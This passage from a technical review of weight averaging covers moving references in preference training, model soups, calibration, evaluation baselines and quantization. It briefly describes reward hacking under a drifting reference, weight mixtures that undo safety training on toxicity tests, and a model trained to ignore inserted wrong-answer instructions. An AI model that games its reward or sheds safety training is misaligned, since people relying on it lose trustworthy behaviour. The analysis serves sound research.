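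A moving reference is useful if the reward remains trustworthy, but dangerous if it doesn't. Ramé and colleagues compared fixed and moving references on Gemma 7B, a language model from Google, over 9,000 steps. With a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for κ = 0.1 and −0.46 for κ = 0.01. Without any penalty, the reward rose quickly, but mostly through reward hacking. The moving reference gave a higher reward at the same KL divergence from the starting model, except that the fixed reference with κ = 0.01 matched it while the divergence was small. So most of its advantage came far from the starting model, where, as they acknowledge, the reward model is easier to hack. They used the largest reward model available, so they had no stronger one with which to check whether the extra reward was real.

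Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, used a moving reference for tasks with reliable rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Each training step changes the policy by

learning rate × (reward gradient − κ × gradient of the KL divergence from the average)

Every ten steps, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the policy (β = 0.99), so it averages the policy over about the last 1,000 steps. It takes no more memory than a fixed reference, which also needs a stored copy of the weights.

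They also work out when this is stable. If h is the largest curvature of the KL divergence, and the reference moves at every step, the gap between policy and average settles down as long as

learning rate × κ × h < 1 + β

Above β, the gap oscillates as it shrinks. The condition only keeps the policy near its average. It doesn't limit how far the two can move together, so a stable run can still end in reward hacking.

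On six sets of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 52.8% with the new method and 50.3% with GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question. Its score on olympiad problems rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. In the second set of experiments, a 3-billion-weight model learned to answer questions with a search engine. The table gives its mean score on seven datasets.

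| Training method | Mean score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2 |
| GRPO, moving reference | 34.8 |
| Moving reference and improved KL estimate | up to 42.5 |

The improved estimate calculates the divergence exactly for the most likely next tokens and samples one of the rest, instead of using only the token that the policy wrote. The two changes together produced the overall relative gain of 35.6%. The moving reference alone added 3.6 percentage points, and the better estimate added up to 7.7 more.

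WARP itself scored only 10.6% on the search tasks. Zhang and Ba attribute this to its penalty on whole answers, which also penalizes each token for any divergence in the tokens after it. This adds a lot of noise in long chains of reasoning. A team copying either method should therefore pay as much attention to how the penalty is calculated as to the choice of reference.

Averaging can also improve a reference model that stays fixed. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* uses the average of two separately fine-tuned models as the reference. The policy could then move farther from the reference without becoming unstable, and it did better than a policy trained the standard way in tests on three open models. Because the reference is fixed, this method avoids the risk of unlimited drift.

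Games are a good setting for a moving reference because the reward comes from the rules, so there is no reward model to exploit. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to play two-player games against themselves. Earlier methods pulled the policy towards choosing every action equally often, which kept it from settling too early on one strategy but also encouraged useless moves. *EMAgnet* instead pulls the policy towards a moving average of itself, which gradually drops those moves while keeping a mixture of recently used strategies.

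Maidment and colleagues measured how much an ideal opponent could gain against each policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, all the methods did about equally well. When players could also forfeit, which is always a bad choice, the moving average did best. In a harder version where players had to walk across a grid to make each choice, the new method learned to play well within 2 million steps, while one older method made no progress for about 7 million. The averaged policy was often harder to exploit than the live one, so it is worth testing as the final model.

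### Combining policies and moving back

WARP also averages finished policies. Ramé and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting weights with the prompts in different orders. The two updates were almost at right angles, so a plain average would have been about 0.71 times as long as either one. They instead used spherical interpolation, which keeps the full length by following an arc between the updates rather than a straight line. Spherical interpolation gave higher rewards than a plain average, with a slightly higher KL divergence. They also tried the formula behind Model Stock, but it failed at such wide angles.

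They then mixed the result with the starting weights, as in WiSE-FT, usually with λ = 0.3. This reduced the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward, so the mixtures had higher rewards than the original training runs at the same divergence. The mixture became the starting point for another round of training.

Direct comparisons of answers show the benefit better than the reward does. On a scale where 0.5 means slightly better and 1 means better, Gemma trained with only the moving reference scored 0.07 against Mixtral, a larger open model. One round of the full method scored 0.13, three rounds 0.18 and five rounds 0.17. Each round trains two policies, so part of the gain may come from extra training. After three rounds, Gemma also scored 66.8% on school mathematics, compared with 55.6% for Google's released version. That version was trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate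 the effect of averaging.

### Recovering lost abilities, and losing safety training

Preference training can make a model worse at things it could do before, an effect known as the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues mixed the weights of models from before and after RLHF to reduce this effect. They measured it by accuracy and by how well the models predicted held-out text.

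Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, also examined calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Using official releases of open models, they mixed each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which had been through all the later training. On a set of difficult science questions, this later training had raised the Gemma models' mean confidence from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy.

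The table shows some of their results for two models. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other columns, including the toxicity test (ToxiGen). They mostly used spherical interpolation, but plain mixing gave very similar results for Gemma.

| Model | λ | Knowledge (%) | Calibration error | Following instructions (%) | Hard mathematics (%) | Toxicity test |
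|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| | 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| | 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| | 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| | 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 (base) | 43.6 | 0.06 | 29.4 | 22.6 | 60.3 |
| | 0.5 | 45.5 | 0.15 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 58.5 |
| | 0.7 | 45.8 | 0.19 | 55.8 | 32.3 | 58.3 |
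| | 0.9 | 45.0 | 0.28 | 56.8 | 35.8 | 58.1 |
| | 1 (tuned) | 43.1 | 0.45 | 71.4 | 49.0 | 82.8 |

Hu and colleagues recommend an equal mix, λ = 0.5, as a simple default. Mixing the two Gemma models equally halved the calibration error and answered more knowledge questions correctly than either model alone. But the mix was almost 30 points worse than the tuned model at following instructions and 13 points worse at mathematics, so it would make a poor assistant. λ = 0.9 looks much better for Gemma because it keeps nearly all of both abilities and still reduces the calibration error by a fifth.

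The toxicity results were different. At λ = 0.9, Gemma's score fell from 86.4 to 58.2, about two thirds of the way down to the base model's score. A weighted average of the two original scores would be 82.1. By the standard of the barrier test, this is a large drop in safety, even though averaging the two models works well for knowledge and mathematics. Qwen's score at λ = 0.9 was also more than 20 points below the weighted average. A barrier test on ordinary benchmarks would have missed these drops.

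The size of the drop needs checking, because many of the scores change abruptly between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, another model in the study, followed 73.0% of instructions, but the mixture at λ = 0.9 followed only 39.2%. The last tenth of the update may matter that much, or the mixtures and the tuned models may have been tested under different conditions, such as differently formatted prompts. In the second case, both the safety loss and part of the calibration gain could be artefacts. Testing λ = 0.95 and 0.99 with identical prompts would help distinguish these explanations. The toxicity test also seems insensitive, since Gemma's score hardly changed between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5.

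Hu and colleagues argue that the base model sets a "safety floor". They claim that a mixture adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model, and that any mixture is at least as safe as the base model. Their measurements don't support the second claim. All nine Qwen mixtures did worse than the base model on the toxicity test, scoring between 57.8 and 59.3 compared with its 60.3. On a test of hazardous knowledge, where a higher score means more risk, every Gemma mixture scored higher than the base model, by up to 2.6 points. These differences are small and could be noise.

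The argument would be weak even if no mixture scored below the base model. Base models are poor at following instructions, which limits their usefulness to someone who wants to cause harm. The equal mix of the Gemma models had almost the same toxicity score as the base model but followed more than twice as many instructions. A model can therefore be more dangerous than its base without scoring worse on a toxicity test. The floor also concerns risk to the world from models that are already public. A company deciding whether to replace its tuned model with a mixture should compare those two, because its users would otherwise get the tuned model.

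Hu and colleagues call for thorough safety tests before anyone uses such a mixture. If overconfidence is the only problem, temperature scaling is a safer remedy because it leaves the weights from safety training untouched. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled examples, which lowers the model's confidence without changing which answer ranks first. It can't restore lost knowledge, and each task needs its own labelled examples.

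## Testing whether the average is better

Whether an average is worth using depends on what a team would otherwise use. Averaging often improves accuracy by less than one percentage point, and a weak baseline or a test set that happens to favor the average can easily produce a gain of that size.

### Choosing the baselines

To count as better, a soup or a checkpoint average should beat the best single model, where that model is chosen on held-out data. The mean accuracy of the individual models and the best test score among them are not fair baselines.

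The usual alternative to averaging along one training run is a run with the same compute and a properly decayed learning rate. Wang and colleagues pretrained a language model with 125 million weights and measured its perplexity on held-out text. Their average of late checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate reached 31.79. This was slightly worse than two runs that decayed the learning rate over the last tenth of training, which reached 31.31 and 31.38 and produced the kind of model a team would normally have released. Averaging seems to lower perplexity by 11% when the average is compared only with the last checkpoint of the constant-rate run, which reached 35.58.

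The decayed run needs tuning too. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) compares cosine and linear decay for language models, with the learning rate tuned separately for each, and finds that cosine decay does no better and sometimes worse. An average that narrowly beats a cosine schedule might therefore lose to a linear one. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* shows that the best final learning rate for an average can also differ from the best one for the last checkpoint, so each method should have its own final learning rate.

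An equal-compute comparison counts every run that went into the average. If a soup's ingredients are left over from a search, the best single model from that search took the same compute. If a team trains the ingredients specially for the soup, the baseline should be a longer run with the same total compute. Huang and colleagues compared their soup with the best checkpoint average along one long run, which is a stronger baseline than a single checkpoint. This is one reason their gain at equal compute was only 0.17 points.

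An average can be useful without beating an ensemble of the same models, since the ensemble takes more computation to use, but comparing the two helps diagnose problems. If the ensemble improves on the best single model and the average doesn't, the models' weights are probably poorly suited to averaging. If neither improves on it, the models probably make much the same errors.

When the averaged models were trained on different data, the comparison should include a single model trained on all the data, because including it can reverse the conclusion.

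### A worked case

*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) tested averages of Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. A typical question is which department should handle a customer's request. A large language model wrote the questions and their labels.

They first fine-tuned Laya four times on the same 2,818 examples, changing only the random seed. On 743 held-out questions, the soup of all four copies scored 92.5%, which was 0.3 percentage points above the copies' mean but slightly below the best copy's 92.6%. That gap is a single question, and choosing the best copy by its score on the test questions overstates its accuracy. Khan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the soup did no harm and did not measurably help.

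They then trained four specialists, each on the same examples plus extra ones for a particular skill. The skills were choosing an option by its description when its name was misleading, sorting personnel requests, ignoring inserted instructions that named a wrong answer, and coping with long stretches of filler text. For each skill, they measured how much of the specialist's gain a merged model kept:

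share kept = (merged model − plain model) / (specialist − plain model)

For example, with misleading names, the plain model scored 32.7% and the specialist 82.3%, so a merged model that scored 57.5% would keep half the specialist's gain.

Khan and colleagues trained a joint model on all the examples as a baseline, using two seeds. The table compares this baseline with several ways of combining the specialists. TIES is the merging method that drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts.

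| Model | General accuracy (%) | Mean share of gains kept (%) | Network runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the four specialists | 94.3 | 52 | 1 |
| Plain model plus all four full changes | 83.6 | 42 | 1 |
| TIES, usual setting | 94.1 | 64 | 1 |
| Ensemble, mean of probabilities | 94.6 | 28 | 4 |
| Ensemble, most confident member | 95.0 | 54 | 4 |
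| Joint training, first seed | 92.9 | 120 | 1 |
| Joint training, second seed | 93.5 | 116 | 1 |

The average is clearly better than the plain model, with higher general accuracy and about half of each new skill. But it gets less than half of the improvement that joint training gets from the extra data. The joint models kept more than 100% because they learned from the extra examples for all four skills.

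Joint training also took less compute than training the specialists. It used 5,544 examples per epoch, while the four specialists together used 13,998, because each specialist's training set included the common examples. A team starting from scratch with all the data should therefore train jointly. Averaging makes more sense if the specialists already exist and their data are unavailable, or if new skills must be added so often that repeated joint training takes too much compute.

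The average did have higher general accuracy than either joint model, by 1.4 and 0.8 points. This fits the distinction between noise and skills, since averaging reduces errors in what all the specialists learned but weakens what only one of them learned. Ensembles that average probabilities can also lose skills, because three members without a skill can outweigh the one that has it, so combining weights instead of outputs does not fully explain the loss.

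Noise may also explain why adding the four full changes failed. The resulting model equals the sum of the four specialists minus three times the plain model. If each model has an independent random error with variance s², the resulting model has a variance of 4s² + 9s² = 13s², while the average of the specialists has only s²/4. Khan and colleagues estimate from runs with different seeds that only about 3% of the squared length of a specialist's change comes from its special training and the rest from noise.

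The exact shares are uncertain. When Khan and colleagues replaced one specialist with copies from two other seeds, the average kept 55% and 46% of the gains instead of 52%, and the sum of full changes kept 57% and 66% instead of 42%. The best TIES setting kept 76%, but they found it by trying several settings on the test questions, so 76% is probably too high. Joint training's lead over the average, at least 65 points, is much larger than any of these variations. However, that result comes from one small model with synthetic data, so the size of the lead may differ in other models.

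### Small gains and selection noise

Wortsman and colleagues chose their soups on about 2% of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 25,600 images. At 81% accuracy, the standard error is

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 25,600) ≈ 0.25 percentage points

As in the barrier test, comparing two models on the same images is more precise. If exactly one model is right on 4% of the images and the models are about equally good, the standard error of the difference is

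√(0.04 / 25,600) = 0.125 percentage points

or 32 images.

A greedy soup keeps a model if adding it doesn't lower held-out accuracy, so the result on a single image can determine whether the model is kept. A model that doesn't change true accuracy has about a 50% chance of being kept. One that lowers true accuracy by 0.05 points still has a 34% chance, and one that lowers it by 0.125 points has a 16% chance.

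These choices also inflate the measured accuracy. The program keeps the lucky results and discards the unlucky ones, so each useless candidate raises the held-out score by an average of 0.05 points. Ten such candidates could add half a point, which would disappear on new images. The inflation is usually smaller than this, because each new model changes a large soup less than a small one.

A stricter rule that requires an improvement of at least one standard error would accept a useless model only 16% of the time, but it would reject about 73% of models that truly add 0.05 points. Whatever the rule, the held-out score of the finished soup overstates its accuracy, which has to be measured on a separate test set.

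Wortsman and colleagues tested their final soups on 50,000 other images. With 4% disagreement, the standard error would be 0.09 points, so the CLIP soup's gain of 0.65 points is far larger than the noise. For the 0.22-point gain of the record-setting ViT-G soup, they used an exact McNemar test. This test counts the images that only one of the two models classified correctly and computes how likely a split at least that uneven would be if the models were equally good. The gain was statistically significant on ImageNet and on four of the five shifted test sets. But with the same 4% disagreement, a gain of 0.1 points would need 160,000 images to reach two standard errors.

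Selection can make an average look worse as well as better. Khan and colleagues measured a barrier of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.5) on the line between two seeds of Laya. The barrier is probably noise. It amounts to five questions out of 743 and is the largest of nine dips. Its lowest point was at λ = 0.1, right beside one of the two models, whereas real barriers tend to peak near the middle. The study evaluated about 156 models, so even if none of them differed from the plain model, about eight of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance.

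A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. The two joint models in the worked case differed only in their seeds, yet their accuracy on questions in other languages was 77.3% and 73.3%. Testing a claim about a method, rather than about one finished model, therefore takes several training runs.

Comparing each run with its own average can measure the gain much more precisely when there are only a few runs. Suppose three runs reach 80.2%, 80.9% and 79.9% without averaging, and their averages reach 80.7%, 81.6% and 80.5%. Treating the two groups as unrelated gives a gain of 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.45. The gains within the runs are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, so the paired standard error is only 0.06. When averaging does not affect training, each run provides such a pair automatically. A comparison with learning-rate decay can be paired by starting both branches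 from the same checkpoint.

### Calibration and subgroups

Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that an EMA usually improved calibration. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, before and after temperature scaling.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary | EMA | Ordinary, scaled | EMA, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 11.75 | 9.46 | 4.67 | 3.13 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.57 | 8.12 | 12.17 | 3.64 |
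| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.38 | 6.20 | 5.60 | 3.37 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.58 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 12.62 | 8.88 | 3.35 | 3.57 |

VGG-16's calibration improved the most, even though its accuracy hardly changed. The smallest calibration errors should be read with caution, because sampling noise keeps this measure above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Morales-Brotons and colleagues sorted the test images by confidence into 100 equal groups, which gives 100 images per group on the CIFAR datasets. At that size, a perfectly calibrated group with 80% accuracy would show an average gap of about 3 points between confidence and accuracy.

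Wortsman and colleagues combined 20 copies of CLIP that differed only in their random seeds into a soup and an ensemble. Both were more accurate than a single copy, but only the ensemble was better calibrated.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues suggest that the EMA benefits from combining diverse solutions along the run, but the stopping point may matter more. They took the EMA at the epoch with the lowest held-out loss. This loss penalises confident mistakes, so choosing by it favours well-calibrated models. They trained the ordinary networks until the learning rate was close to zero, giving them more opportunity to become overconfident. Wortsman and colleagues averaged copies of CLIP after all of them had finished fine-tuning, so any overconfidence the copies shared could remain in the soup. Comparing the EMA with the ordinary weights from the epoch where their own held-out loss was lowest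 would help separate the effect of averaging from that of stopping early.

Another advantage of ensembles is that disagreement between their models lowers their confidence. Suppose one model scores class A 4 points above class B and another scores B 4 points above A. Each is 98% confident, but their averaged scores give each class 50%. A soup is a single network with no such link between disagreement and confidence. Averaging the weights may remove the errors that caused the disagreement and still leave the network very confident. If a soup's scores were exactly the average of its ingredients' scores, the soup and the ensemble would have the same calibration, so the difference must arise because scores change nonlinearly with the weights.

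Each average should have its own temperature before its calibration is compared. Khan and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's temperature for every mixture of the original Laya and its plain fine-tuned version. The calibration error was 31.2% at λ = 0.1 and 2.9% at λ = 0.9. Part of this difference may come from an unsuitable temperature rather than from the weights.

Overall accuracy can also hide a loss on a small group of examples. If 95% of examples gain 1 point and the other 5% lose 10 points, the total still rises by 0.45 points. The average of Laya's specialists had slightly higher general accuracy than the specialist trained to ignore inserted instructions. But on questions with such instructions, the average scored about 91% and the specialist 95%. This test had only 106 questions, so the difference is about five answers. A test of an important group needs enough examples to detect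 the loss a team wants to avoid.

### Averages for low-precision models

The best average can change when a team rounds a language model's weights to a few bits each, as Wang and colleagues found.

Their analysis weighs the lag, measured by the mean age of the checkpoints, m, against the remaining noise, measured by the sum of the squared shares, R. For a chosen penalty p on lag, they find the shares that minimise

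R + p × m²

Setting p = 0 gives a plain average, and increasing p moves the average towards the latest checkpoint. For ten checkpoints, a plain average has m = 4.5 and R = 0.10. Shares that decrease linearly with age have m = 3 and R = 0.127, so they reduce the lag by a third but leave 27% more noise variance than the plain average.

Rounding adds an error that depends on the number of bits, b. The available values are 2ᵇ − 1 steps apart from lowest to highest, so the squared rounding error is proportional to

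1/(2ᵇ − 1)²

Using 4 bits gives 15 steps across the weights' range, but using 2 bits gives only 3, so the squared rounding error is 25 times as large. Noise in the weights increases this error further by widening the range. Wang and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, a plain average is best at or below a critical precision, and above it the average should favour recent checkpoints.

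Wang and colleagues tested this on language models of three sizes, using two common rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ. For each model, they compared six averages of the same ten checkpoints. The reversal already described for the smallest model held at all three sizes and with both methods. Perplexity tended to be lower for averages with less noise at 2 bits and for those with less lag at 4 bits. The three models were trained separately, so each is independent evidence of the reversal, although the six averages for each model are not independent of one another. The theory uses a simplified version of GPTQ, and the researchers used a small digit classifier rather than language models to check its assumptions about training.

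They also compared averaging with learning-rate decay in the largest model. Across 4, 3 and 2 bits, the average had a lower mean perplexity than two decayed runs, with the largest advantage at 2 bits. Lower curvature may be one reason. In the smallest model, the curvatures in all directions summed to 1,385 for the average and 1,859 for the decayed runs. In the quadratic approximation, random rounding errors of the same size would therefore raise the average's loss about three quarters as much as they would raise the loss of the decayed runs.

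The ten checkpoints in these experiments spanned an unusually long window of 4,500 out of about 15,000 steps, or 30% of the run, while decay took up only the last 10%. A shorter window might have reduced the average's disadvantage before rounding and weakened the preference for recent checkpoints at 4 bits. A team that plans to compress its model should round every candidate the same way and choose between the rounded versions.

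### Common failures

An average can be much less accurate than the best model in it. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 32 copies of BERT-large to classify sentiment, with learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. The best copy reached 92.2% accuracy, but the average of all 32 reached only 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The greedy soup reached 92.3%.

A programming error can look the same. Many language models share one set of weights between their input and output layers, and Wortsman and colleagues warn that code which averages weights in place must handle these shared weights correctly. Khan and colleagues checked their code by computing the same average in two ways and confirming that the predictions matched.

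If the average is no better after the learning rate has decayed, there is often no error. Ajroldi and colleagues found only slight gains at that point, and gains that small may be undetectable.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Quick test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy collapses to chance | A loss barrier separates the models, or the code combines the wrong weights | Evaluate the midpoint of each pair, and rebuild the average with separate code | Correct the code, select models greedily, or use an ensemble |
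| The average is worse than the last checkpoint | The window is too long, or the average still contains starting weights | Try shorter windows on the same checkpoints, and calculate the starting weights' share, βᵗ | Shorten the window or start averaging later |
| The average works only after recomputing statistics | The stored batch-normalisation statistics don't match the averaged weights | Recompute them on training data and test again | Recompute them for every average and save them with the weights |
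| Overall accuracy rises but one group does worse | Averaging has diluted a skill that only some ingredients have | Compare the average with each ingredient on that group | Change the ingredients or their shares, or train one model on all the data |
| Averaging gives no gain after decay | Decay has already removed most of the noise | Average checkpoints from a branch with a higher final learning rate | Keep the decayed model unless the average from that branch beats it |
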